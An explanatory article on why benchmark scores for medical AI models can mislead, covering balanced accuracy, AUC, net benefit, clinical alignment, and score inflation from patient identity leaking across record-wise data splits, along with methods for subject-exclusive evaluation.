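# Benchmark scores and clinical alignment in medical AI: why they diverge and how to detect what accuracy hides

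## What does a benchmark score say about a medical AI model, and what does it leave out?

Medical AI models use data that clinics already collect to estimate something about a patient, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a brain recording points to dementia. Developers usually report a model's performance as a score on a benchmark, a standard test with known answers. That score can depend heavily on how they ran the test. One published evaluation of a model that detects chronic stress from an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp) reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, tested three models of the same general type on the same dataset, but only on people whose recordings had not been used in training. Those models scored 0.43 to 0.50, no better than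 the 0.50 expected from guessing.

Both numbers can be correct, each for the test that produced it. Neither reveals what the models had learned about stress.

### How a benchmark is built

*Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks as structured combinations of tasks, datasets and metrics. To build one, someone collects patient data, labels each case with the right answer, holds some cases out of training as a test set, and picks a formula that turns the model's answers on those cases into a number. Each step involves a choice, and *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that choices of data, task and metric can produce misleading conclusions.

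The organisers of RARE25, a 2025 competition, documented their benchmark in unusual detail in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026). Models had to spot early neoplasia (tissue that is cancerous or on the way to becoming so) in endoscope images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The public training set held 3,095 images from two Dutch hospitals, of which 158 showed neoplasia. The organisers kept the test set of more than 26,000 images private. They labelled its older images by starting from patient lists linked to pathology reports, then checking the images for a visible lesion. Teams could try out a model on a smaller validation set once a day but had only one attempt at the test set, because a team that submits repeatedly ends up fitting its model to the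 test.

Before a model gives an answer, it turns the scan, recording, record or text it receives into a list of numbers called a **representation**, or embedding, which the benchmark score does not measure. For example, five seconds of EEG from 19 electrodes, sampled 200 times a second, contain 19,000 numbers. LaBraM, one of the models that Lin and colleagues tested, turns them into a representation of 200 numbers. A classifier then converts the representation into a probability, in the simplest case by doing little more than taking a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all the five-second windows in a recording and assigned the recording to one of two classes depending on whether the average passed 0.5.

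Nobody decides in advance what the 200 numbers stand for. LaBraM is a **foundation model**, meaning a model that developers pretrain on a large amount of unlabelled data and that they or others then adapt to particular tasks. Its developers pretrained it on about 2,500 hours of EEG by hiding patches of the signal and training the model to fill them in. The pretraining used no diagnoses, so the resulting representation holds whatever helps to reconstruct missing signal, which may or may not include traces of disease. To adapt the model, researchers either train only the small classifier on top or retrain the whole model on labelled recordings.

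### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It misleads when one class is rare. Take 100 patients, 90 healthy and 10 sick, and a program that answers "healthy" every time. The program is right about 90 of them, so its accuracy is 90%, and it has found nobody. **Balanced accuracy** works out the accuracy within each class and then takes the average. The program gets 100% of the healthy patients and 0% of the sick ones, which makes 50%. With two classes the formula is

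balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

where sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model classes as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it classes as healthy. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) extends this to any number of classes by averaging the share correct in each. Random guessing among C classes then scores 1/C, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out, however rare some of the classes are.

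One team in RARE25 reported 97.25% accuracy on images it had held back from the training data. The always-healthy program would have scored nearly as well, at about 95%, because about 95% of the training images show no neoplasia. The team's other published rates are consistent with a held-back set of 619 images in which the model found 21 of 32 with neoplasia and raised 6 false alarms. On those counts, the model missed about a third of the images with neoplasia, and its balanced accuracy was 82%.

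Balanced accuracy can also mislead when disease is very rare. The RARE25 organisers assumed 100 healthy images for every one with neoplasia. At that ratio, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and therefore 90% balanced accuracy, would correctly flag 90 of the 100 images with neoplasia in a set of 10,100, but it would also raise 1,000 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong. Jaspers and colleagues give this burden of false alarms as one reason balanced accuracy can overstate a model's usefulness.

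Most models output a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a "yes". The **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUROC) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A model that ranks every sick patient above every healthy one has an AUC of 1. A model that can't tell the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.5, and so does the always-healthy program, because it gives everyone the same score.

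The AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below any threshold for cancer surgery. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its probabilities.

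The same data show that a model with a good AUC may barely improve decisions. Clinicians often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, giving the more extensive operation to women whose estimated risk is at or above it. At that threshold, the model caught 414 of the 434 cancers and wrongly flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours, for an accuracy of 79%. But accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, while the 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad. *Net benefit* accounts for this difference by taking the true positives, subtracting a ninth of the false positives, and dividing by the number of patients. ADNEX scores 0.44, compared with 0.43 for simply giving all 894 women the extensive operation. The model beat that policy at every threshold clinicians considered reasonable, from 5% to 40%, but its AUC of 0.91 doesn't reveal how small the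 margin is at 10%. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUC above which one can call a model useful.

### What "clinical alignment" means

Researchers increasingly use the term "clinical alignment" for what clinicians need from a model, which is separate from what these statistics measure, but the term has no single agreed meaning. *ClinAlign* (2026) uses "healthcare alignment" to mean that a model's responses match professional standards and clinicians' preferences. *MedPAIR* (2025) examines whether a model and physician trainees treat the same parts of a case as relevant, and *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a diagnosis rests on the symptoms that are critical in clinical reasoning. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) applies the term to AI judges and measures how closely their marks agree with those of licensed clinicians. In *Alignment Plausibility* (2026),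 Williams, Zannone and Mateen use it to mean adherence to the values of clinical practice, such as putting a patient's long-term wellbeing ahead of immediate reassurance.

A model's measured agreement with clinicians depends on which clinicians are asked. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses "clinical alignment" to mean how physicians judge a model's reasoning and the feasibility of its treatment plans. In the study, two specialists compared plans without knowing where they came from. They preferred the plan of a conventionally trained language model in 51% of cases, that of a second model with better automatic scores in 26%, and that of the patient's own physician in 23%. Because there were only two reviewers and they agreed only marginally with each other, this is weak evidence about which model is better, but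 it does show that matching the treating physician's plan is different from producing the plan specialists prefer.

**Clinical alignment** here means how well a model's measurements, rankings or statements match what a clinician needs to make the right decision about a patient. A model that repeats a common medical mistake is poorly aligned even though it agrees with clinicians. A model may still be well aligned if it reaches sound estimates by a method no physician would use.

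In AI safety research, "alignment" has a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses it for creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that other authors define its terms in non-equivalent ways. On a narrow reading of this definition, a classifier that accurately predicts the label its developers chose is aligned, even if the label is a poor one and the classifier is therefore clinically misaligned.

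### Representational failures and shortcuts

A model can also lose clinically important information and still predict accurately. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) describe how this happens with patient records in *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data*. A model trained to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days arranges patients by whatever bears on readmission, so differences between kinds of anaemia may fade. The paper gives a hypothetical example of two representations of the same blood-test data, both with an AUC of 0.95 on one prediction task. One separates patients with microcytic anaemia (unusually small red cells, often from a lack of iron) from patients whose anaemia comes from inflammation, while the other merges them. The AUC doesn't reveal this difference because it measures only performance on that task.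 If a hospital then reuses the merged representation to look up patients similar to the one being treated, it can get back people with a different illness.

This is a **representational failure**, in which the model's representation is organised by something other than the clinical property of interest or merges cases that clinicians must tell apart.

A **shortcut** is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the clinical evidence the task is about. RARE25 offers a possible example. When the organisers removed identifying details from the training images, the process left compression marks on some of them, but the test images have none. If the marks had been more common on images with neoplasia, a model could have learned to look for them. One team added artificial masks to the corners of its training images to discourage shortcuts. A model that depends on a shortcut will often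 have a representation organised around it, which makes this a representational failure too. The merged anaemias are a representational failure without a shortcut, because the model misses a distinction but does not rely on a spurious cue.

### Three questions a score leaves open

A high score alone does not show whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, which evidence the model used, or whether the label represents what the clinician needs.

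Keeping test data independent of training data is harder than it sounds. One RARE25 team had an AUC of 0.99 in its internal tests but a much weaker result on the competition's leaderboard. The team suspected that an older image collection it had used for pretraining shared images with the competition data, but it could not determine whether this was so. For language models, the test questions may already be in the training text. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 53 medical benchmarks, and according to Desikan and colleagues, 92% of them did not address this problem. Even without duplicate files, the test set is not independent if the training set contains other recordings of the same patient.

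Even if the cases are independent, the model may have relied on the wrong evidence. Another RARE25 team split its data by group to prevent leakage and averaged an AUC of 0.95, but the AUC fell to 0.77 on a separate development set. The model may have learned something peculiar to the two training hospitals, or it may have learned real signs of neoplasia that look different under another hospital's imaging conditions. The two AUCs cannot distinguish between these explanations. For EEG, Lin and colleagues argue that even a high score on new people is ambiguous, because it may reflect a marker of the disease, stable bodily traits that happen to accompany the diagnosis in that group, or a mixture.

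All these metrics also assume that the label is correct. **Construct validity** means whether a test or label measures the real-world quality it is taken to measure. Williams and colleagues give the example of health systems that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need, which led to racial bias. People who receive less care than they need cost less, so they appear healthier than they are. A model could predict cost perfectly and still repeat this error in every decision. The RARE25 labels are far closer to the clinical question, but where the organisers judged by eye whether a lesion was visible, a model that detected one they had overlooked would score lower for it. Checking whether a label matches clinical reality requires evidence from outside the benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* gives a benchmark one mark out of two for a theoretical discussion of its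 link to clinical performance, and requires at least some preliminary data for the second.

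## How can a model score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease?

Most medical datasets hold many records from each person, so a test set can easily share patients with the training set. Five minutes of EEG can be cut into 150 two-second windows, and a single brain scan into dozens of slices. Researchers divide recordings and scans because neural networks need many training examples and patients are hard to recruit. The diagnosis applies to the person, so all 150 windows have the same label.

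In a **record-wise split**, a developer pools everyone's windows and assigns them at random to a training set or a test set, so nearly every person has windows in both. The model might train on a hundred or so windows from one woman, all labelled "Alzheimer's". Those windows are also alike for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's, such as the electrical properties of her skull and how the electrodes sat that day. If the rest of her windows, in the test set, resemble the ones in training, the model can repeat the label and be right without having learned anything that would help with the next patient.

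**Identity confounding** occurs when a model predicts a diagnosis by recognising the person. It can happen without names or patient numbers, and without the developer knowing. A **subject-exclusive split** prevents it by putting all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set.

### Four people and their walking speeds

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, while the other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person always walks at the same speed and contributes ten measurements. The model has to predict the diagnosis from the speed.

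If we hold out one measurement from the slow healthy person, nine identical measurements remain in the training set, all labelled healthy. Nobody else walks at a speed of 0.4, so a model that looks up the matching speed gets the answer right. The same is true of every measurement from every person, so the record-wise accuracy is 100%.

Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy on new people at roughly 50%, but they don't name a classifier, and the figure depends on which one is used. The simplest is a single cut-off speed above which everyone counts as healthy. With the slow healthy person left out, the best cut-off for the other three lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so that person, who walks at 0.4, is wrongly classified as having Parkinson's. With the faster Parkinson's patient left out, the best cut-off lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so that patient, who walks at 0.6, is wrongly classified as healthy.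 The fastest and slowest people are classified correctly, so the classifier gets two out of four right, which agrees with the paper.

Scoring 100% here takes a classifier that can memorise particular speeds, because no single cut-off separates the healthy pair from the other pair. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this by giving each new record the label of the most similar training record. It scores 100% under the record-wise split and 0% on new people. The 0% is specific to this example, in which the diagnoses alternate from slowest to fastest, so the person closest in speed always has the other diagnosis. Still, it shows that a perfect record-wise score does not guarantee any accuracy on new people.

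To see when this matters in less artificial data, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients whose measurements they built from known ingredients:

measurement = *a* × disease + *b* × person + *c* × record + *d* × feature

Here "disease" is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. "Person" is a random number drawn once for each individual on each feature, "record" is a random number drawn anew each time, and "feature" is a small random term that is the same for everyone. The researchers fixed *a* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, then varied *b* and *c* between 0 and 2. Each simulated person had 100 records of 10 features, and each dataset had between 4 and 32 people. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers measured its true error rate on ten more simulated people.

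When the dataset had few people, increasing *b* alone sharply raised the subject-exclusive error but did not change the record-wise error. Larger differences between people make the disease harder to find, but they also make each person easier to recognise. The subject-exclusive error stayed close to the true error. The record-wise error was far too low, especially in the smallest datasets, and was still too low with 32 people.

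Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to make clinical predictions, and found that 28 had split their data by record. Among the papers with a usable accuracy figure, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by subject. The papers tackled different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups of papers about equally often.

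### Two tests for identity confounding

A direct check is to replace the diagnoses with the patients' identities and train the classifier again. Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, did this with heart MRI from 45 patients in four groups, three with heart disease and one healthy. Under a record-wise split, their network put 2.1% of images in the wrong group. When retrained to identify which of the 45 patients an image came from, it was wrong for only 1.5%, although picking one of 45 should be harder than picking one of four. The error for disease groups was 47% on patients absent from training, but this figure is imprecise because the test set had only one patient from each group.

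This check establishes that the records give away who the person is. Whether a diagnostic classifier exploits that is another matter, and Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test for it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set, ignoring who they came from.
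2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, moving each person's labels as a block. Someone with Parkinson's may become a "control", but then does so in every one of their records.
3. Train the classifier on the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels in the test set.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times (1,000 in the paper) and collect the scores.

The shuffled diagnoses are fictitious, so on average there is no disease for the classifier to find, but each person keeps the same diagnosis in training and test. If the AUCs centre above 0.5, the classifier must be recognising people. The researcher then compares the AUC from the real diagnoses with the shuffled ones. If it is above nearly all of them, the classifier probably learned about the disease as well. If it falls in the middle, there is no evidence that it did.

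Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They started with 22 men, half of them with the disease, who had each made at least 100 voice recordings. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUCs centred on 0.95, which would normally look excellent, and the AUC for the real diagnoses fell in the middle of their range. Finger-tapping data from another group of 22 gave a better result. The shuffled scores were again well above 0.5, but the real score was in the tail of their distribution, so the classifier had detected some sign of the disease as well as the patients' identities.

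The shuffled AUCs tended to fall as the groups grew to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. The researchers attributed this to more people being harder to tell apart. The larger groups also included people with as few as 10 recordings, who would be harder for a model to learn to recognise.

The test requires one fixed label per person, so it doesn't directly suit a condition whose severity changes between recordings. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also used their results to answer Little and colleagues, who had argued that subject-exclusive splits can leave a model under-fitted. Chaibub Neto's group saw some under-fitting, but concluded that it could not by itself explain the gap between the two splits.

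In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) ran both tests on the movements of 40 children, 20 with autism and 20 without, matched for age, sex, IQ and height. The children reached for a bottle to put it in a box, pour from it or hand it to someone, which gave 1,600 recorded movements. Under a record-wise split, the classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, even with only four children in the training set. A classifier trained to identify the child was also 100% accurate. In the block shuffle, every run with fictitious diagnoses scored above 50%, and the real diagnoses did not score significantly better (*p* = 0.17).

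These movements do carry some signal of autism, although the shuffle alone might suggest otherwise. On children absent from training, the classifier reached 75% accuracy, well above chance (*p* = 0.01). The record-wise test could not reveal this signal because recognising the child was already enough for a perfect score.

The leak can damage the model as well as the score. Before training, a developer chooses settings, such as how strongly to penalise complicated solutions, usually by keeping whichever score best in a trial run. When Cavallo and colleagues chose them with record-wise trials and tested the finished classifier on new children, its accuracy was 58%, which they could not distinguish from chance. Settings chosen with subject-exclusive trials gave the 75%. Record-wise trials favour settings that help the classifier recognise familiar children, so the resulting classifier does worse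 on new ones.

### How much the score rises, by type of data

Several groups have run the same models on the same data under both splits. The best-known comparison for EEG is *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024), which reused two published neural networks unchanged. One network's task was to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 who reported memory problems but had no measurable impairment. The other's was to detect seizures in recordings from 14 people with epilepsy.

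Two studies from autumn 2026 repeat the exercise on other conditions. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, trained one random forest on EEGs from 121 children, 61 of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and another on EEGs from 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, compared six models on the same 121 children.

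Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three image networks on individual brain MRI slices to separate healthy people from people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, with groups of 200 people and again with groups of 34. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used 10,661 photographs of single blood cells, some healthy and some from acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, taken from 73 people.

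| Data and task | People | Record-wise | Subject-exclusive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, Alzheimer's dementia | 98 | 99.8% accuracy | 53.0% | Brookshire and colleagues |
| EEG, seizures | 14 | 79.1% accuracy | 65.1% | Brookshire and colleagues |
| EEG, ADHD, random forest | 121 | 95.6% balanced accuracy | 61.0% | Aggul |
| EEG, Parkinson's, random forest | 149 | 92.0% balanced accuracy | 56.2% | Aggul |
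| EEG, ADHD, support vector machine | 121 | 90.0% accuracy | 65.6% | Geethapriya and Pattabiraman |
| EEG, ADHD, convolutional network | 121 | 75.2% accuracy | 72.7% | Geethapriya and Pattabiraman |
| Brain MRI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 94–99% accuracy | 66–69% | Yagis and colleagues |
| Brain MRI, Alzheimer's | 34 | 99% accuracy | 54–57% | Yagis and colleagues |
| Brain MRI, Parkinson's | 200 | 94–96% accuracy | 47–48% | Yagis and colleagues |
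| Brain MRI, Parkinson's | 34 | 93–98% accuracy | 43–54% | Yagis and colleagues |
| Blood cells, leukaemia | 73 | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.88 | Albzour |

In the Parkinson's rows for MRI, the networks did no better than chance on new people, but the same networks looked nearly perfect under the slice-level split. Yagis and colleagues then randomly assigned a diagnosis to each of the 200 people in one Alzheimer's dataset, which amounts to a single round of the block shuffle. The networks still scored 94% to 96% when the split was by slice, and about 50% when it was by person. A network can therefore reach 95% slice-level accuracy whether it can partly detect the disease, can't detect it at all, or was trained on random diagnoses.

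Some published results have depended on recognising the patient. Yagis and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 96.25% accuracy for Alzheimer's on the same 200 people they studied. The paper's released code shows that the data was split by scan slice, so slices from one person could appear in both the training and test sets. When Yagis and colleagues tested their own networks of a similar design, the networks scored about 97% with the data split by slice and 66% with it split by person.

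Researchers can't always establish what went wrong. Nicholas, To and colleagues (2022), in *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease*, tried to replicate a study that had classified stages of Alzheimer's from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity over time. The original study reported a median accuracy of 99.8% over seven comparisons. The replication used 25 people per diagnostic group and 700 slices per person. Its median accuracy was 46% when the data were split by person and 84% when they were split by slice. Splitting by slice came much closer to the original result, but the original paper stated that it had split by person. Nicholas and colleagues could not get the original code and used a later release of the patient data, so the cause of the discrepancy remains unknown.

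*Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) tested one small network on three public datasets from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image thin layers of tissue. Neighbouring OCT slices are micrometres apart and share even their noise. On one set of retinal images, accuracy was 89.9% when the training and test data were split by image and 60.3% when they were split by patient or volume. On 18,480 images of healthy and cancerous breast tissue, the two figures were 97.8% and 93.5%.

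The third dataset, a much-downloaded collection of retinal images, came split into training and test sets. In its second version, 92% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The network scored 91.1% on the supplied split. When Tampu and colleagues split the images again at random, so that the two sets shared patients but not identical images, it scored 77.0%. When they also kept patients or volumes separate, it scored 66.9%. Copied images and shared patients each seem to have added ten points or more, though the images in the three test sets differed.

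### Why the size of the effect varies

The inflation varies partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A record-wise split can add at most the difference between 100% and the model's accuracy on new patients. That difference was 6.5 points for the breast-tissue network, which gained about four, and more than 50 points for the Parkinson's MRI networks, which gained nearly that much. The inflation can therefore be largest where a model is least able to detect the disease, which is also where a developer most needs a reliable score.

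Small groups widen the gap between record-wise accuracy and accuracy on new people. In the Alzheimer's MRI data, the gap grew from about 30 points with 200 people to between 41 and 45 with 34. The networks had fewer examples to learn the disease from, so their accuracy on new people fell. They also had fewer people to tell apart, and their record-wise accuracy stayed as high as before. Yagis and colleagues mention another group's comparison with 666 people, in which balanced accuracy was 79% when the data were split by person and 100% when they were split by slice.

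The benefit of recognising a person also depends on whether all of that person's records have the same label. Everyone in the seizure data contributed both seizure and non-seizure segments, so recognising the person did not reveal the label. Brookshire and colleagues offer this as the reason the gap was 14 points for seizures and 47 for Alzheimer's. The remaining 14 points may arise because a network can learn what a seizure looks like in a particular patient. Saeb and colleagues found a similar gap in phone-sensor data from 30 people who all did the same six activities, such as sitting and walking. The error in identifying the activity was about 2% with a record-wise split and 7% to 9% with a subject-exclusive one.

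Scores also depend on how similar the records are to each other. Aggul used two-second windows that overlapped by half, while Geethapriya and Pattabiraman used four-second windows that didn't overlap. Both tried a random forest on the same 121 children. Under the record-wise split, it reached 95.6% balanced accuracy with overlapping windows and 86.3% accuracy with separate ones. On new children, the figures were 61.0% and 65.1%. Overlap probably accounts for some of the difference, although the two studies also computed different features from the EEG.

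In the second of these studies, how far scores fell on new children depended heavily on the model. The support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, lost 24 points. The convolutional network, which learns its own features from the raw signal, lost 2.5. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that convolutional networks resist identity confounding, whereas the measures of signal power given to the support vector machine tend to capture a person's stable traits.

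That conclusion is too broad, because the Alzheimer's network that Brookshire and colleagues tested was also a convolutional network working on raw EEG, and it lost 47 points. One plausible reason for the difference is the length of training. Brookshire and colleagues ran a fixed 70 passes through the data, while Geethapriya and Pattabiraman stopped once the loss on held-back data no longer improved, which may have ended training before the network memorised individuals. A small gap also doesn't mean that a model has learned more about the disease. On new children, the convolutional network and the support vector machine had the same AUC, 0.72. The network was more accurate, but it leaned strongly towards diagnosing ADHD, flagging 88% of the windows from children with ADHD and 47% of those from children without it.

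The leukaemia result is mild for similar reasons. Albzour measured the gap only for classifiers trained on fixed features from a network that had been trained on everyday photographs and not retrained on blood cells. Such classifiers have less opportunity to learn one patient's staining or cell texture. Albzour expects a larger gap for networks retrained on the cells, but did not test this.

### A brain-tumour dataset full of copies

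The second version of a popular brain-tumour dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle, released in February 2026, contains 7,200 MRI slices in four classes: three kinds of tumour and no tumour. Its curator stated that he had removed duplicates and the overlap between training and test images. But when Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) audited it for *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of whether simulated quantum circuits improve tumour classification, they found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set.

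Duong and colleagues' first search had found only 757 because it missed mirrored and rotated images, which turned out to be very common. They also matched slices to one of the original collections to find out which patient each of 4,846 images came from. All but two of the 917 test images from that collection came from patients who also appeared in the training set.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 8 percentage points once no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, and networks retrained on the scans still reached about 94%. Duong and colleagues measured this fall against an earlier split of their own, from which they had already removed the overlaps that their first search detected. The fall therefore reflects only the overlaps that search missed, not the effect of the 79%. The missed overlaps were mirrored and rotated copies and other slices from the same patients. For models that used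 fixed image features, accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on images with a copy in training, by 2 to 7 points on images that shared only a patient with the training set, and by close to zero on average on the rest.

The supplied test set can't provide the missing comparison. Only 87 of its images have neither a copy nor a known patient in the training set, and 74 of these are gliomas (a type of tumour) from a different source. The models did badly on those 74, possibly for reasons unrelated to copying. Duong and colleagues overlooked this problem when they compared copied with uncopied test images and put the effect of leakage below half a point. They later withdrew the estimate.

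The true fall may also be larger than 3 to 8 points, because many images have no patient identifier and the patient-based split could group them only by resemblance. The remaining 94% score does not prove that the networks recognise tumours either, because separating patients removes only one of the possible shortcuts. Under the same split, a simple classifier given each image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, far too coarse to show most details of a tumour, still chose the correct class out of four 78% of the time.

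### Do papers still split by slice?

Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 papers published since 2018 that used deep learning to identify disorders from EEG. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split between training and test data. The true number may be a little higher, because the reviewers assumed a record-wise split whenever a paper described cutting up recordings and did not mention keeping each person's data together. For Alzheimer's disease, the 2025 scoping review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* found that 2 of 44 deep-learning studies met all three of its criteria for credible results. Those criteria require more than a correct split, so the other 42 studies did not necessarily mix patients between training and test data.

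Leukaemia research shows a similar pattern. Albzour lists five earlier studies that split the same cell images at random and reported accuracies of up to 97.9%. Two others used the official test set, which shares no patients with the training data, and reported F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.88 to 0.90.

The practice continues in recent papers. Duong and colleagues examined seven studies from 2025 and 2026 that classified brain MRI with partly quantum models and reported accuracies between 94% and 98.6%. Only one of the seven split its data by patient, and none reported checking for duplicates. Seven papers from one niche aren't enough to estimate how common the problem is across medical AI, and two other studies from 2026 did address leakage in the Kaggle dataset.

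## How should a subject-exclusive evaluation be run, and what does it not test?

A subject-exclusive split works only if the developer knows which records belong to whom and keeps the test patients out of every later decision. The steps, in order, are:

1. Trace every record to a person. Look for duplicate files, altered copies, identifiers that two people share and people who have two identifiers.
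2. Assign people to the training and test sets, and let their records follow.
3. Use only the training people for anything calculated across records, such as scaling, filling in missing values and selecting features. Make augmented copies (rotated or otherwise altered versions of a record) only after the split.
4. Choose the model's settings, and when to stop training, on people set aside from within the training group.
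5. Combine each test person's records into one prediction, then count people.

*Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* (Ugail, Howard and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a public dataset in which the first step is easy to get wrong. The dataset has one folder for people with depression and another for healthy people, and labels such as "S1" appear in both folders but refer to different people. A program that treated "S1" as one person would average a depressed person's results with a healthy person's, and neither diagnosis would be correct for that average. Ugail and colleagues added the diagnosis to each label, which left them with 56 distinct people. The opposite mistake, treating one person with two labels as two people, can put that person in both the training and test sets without anyone noticing.

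Processing that uses only each person's own data is safe before the split. Ugail and colleagues filtered the EEG, cut it into windows and discarded windows with extreme amplitudes, all of which meet this condition. Scaling does not, because it subtracts an average and divides by a spread, both calculated over many people. They calculated these from the training people and applied them unchanged to the rest. For each test person, they averaged the probabilities over all windows to make a single diagnosis.

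### Tuning on separate people

Developers train a neural network in repeated passes through the data and usually stop when its results on people held out of training no longer improve. If those people are also the test set, the developer has chosen the pass that happens to work best on them. **Nested cross-validation** avoids this with two loops. The outer loop sets aside people for testing. The inner loop splits everyone else into training and validation groups, and the developer uses only the validation group to decide when to stop.

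Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 networks to measure the difference this makes in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*. They used four network designs on three tasks, including detecting Parkinson's disease in 81 people and distinguishing between Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and good health in 88 people. All the comparisons below kept each person's data in a single partition, so the networks could not score higher by recognising people from the training data.

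DeepConvNet's score still varied widely with how many people were held out at a time. When Del Pup and colleagues held out about a tenth of the people and used those same people to decide when to stop training, its median balanced accuracy for Parkinson's was 53%, the lowest of the four designs. It rose to 100%, the highest of the four, when they did the same with one person at a time. This is probably because a network's answers can switch between "Parkinson's" and "healthy" from one training pass to the next, so stopping based on one person can select a pass that classifies that person correctly. ShallowConvNet, the smallest design, scored highest when separate people were used for validation.

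Nesting also gave each test group several scores, one for each choice of validation people. For the largest network on the Parkinson's task, scores for the same test group could differ by more than 40 percentage points. If a paper reports only one such split, its result may be due to luck.

### Leave-one-person-out, grouped folds and a held-out test set

In grouped *k*-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the people into *k* groups and tests on each group in turn, after training on the others. Leave-one-person-out makes every group a single person. A held-out test set is one group that the developer sets aside at the start and uses once. For the 88 people in the dementia task, the schemes compare as follows:

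| Scheme | Test people at a time | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set (20%) | about 18 | 1 |
| Grouped 10-fold | 8 or 9 | 10 |
| Leave-one-person-out | 1 | 88 |
| Nested grouped 10-fold | 8 or 9 | 100 |
| Nested leave-one-person-out | 1 | 7,656 |

Leave-one-person-out cross-validation appeals to researchers with few patients because it trains the model on everyone but one person. But each test then uses only that person's data. If that person has only one diagnosis, researchers can't calculate an AUC for the test, since an AUC compares sick people with healthy ones. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Gaël Varoquaux advises against leaving out one case at a time. He recommends many repeated splits, each with 10% to 20% of the data in the test set.

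A held-out test set offers the best protection against a developer tuning an algorithm to the test data. In their part of the review, Saeb's group point out that even when the algorithm has never seen the test subjects' data, its developer has seen the results and may adjust settings after each disappointing one. They suggest setting aside a large test set at the start or running a preregistered replication. With only a few dozen patients, though, the result from a single held-out set depends heavily on who is in it, so nested cross-validation with folds grouped by patient is the better choice.

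### People set the precision

Suppose a model classifies 8 of 10 test patients correctly. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that behaves well in small samples, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

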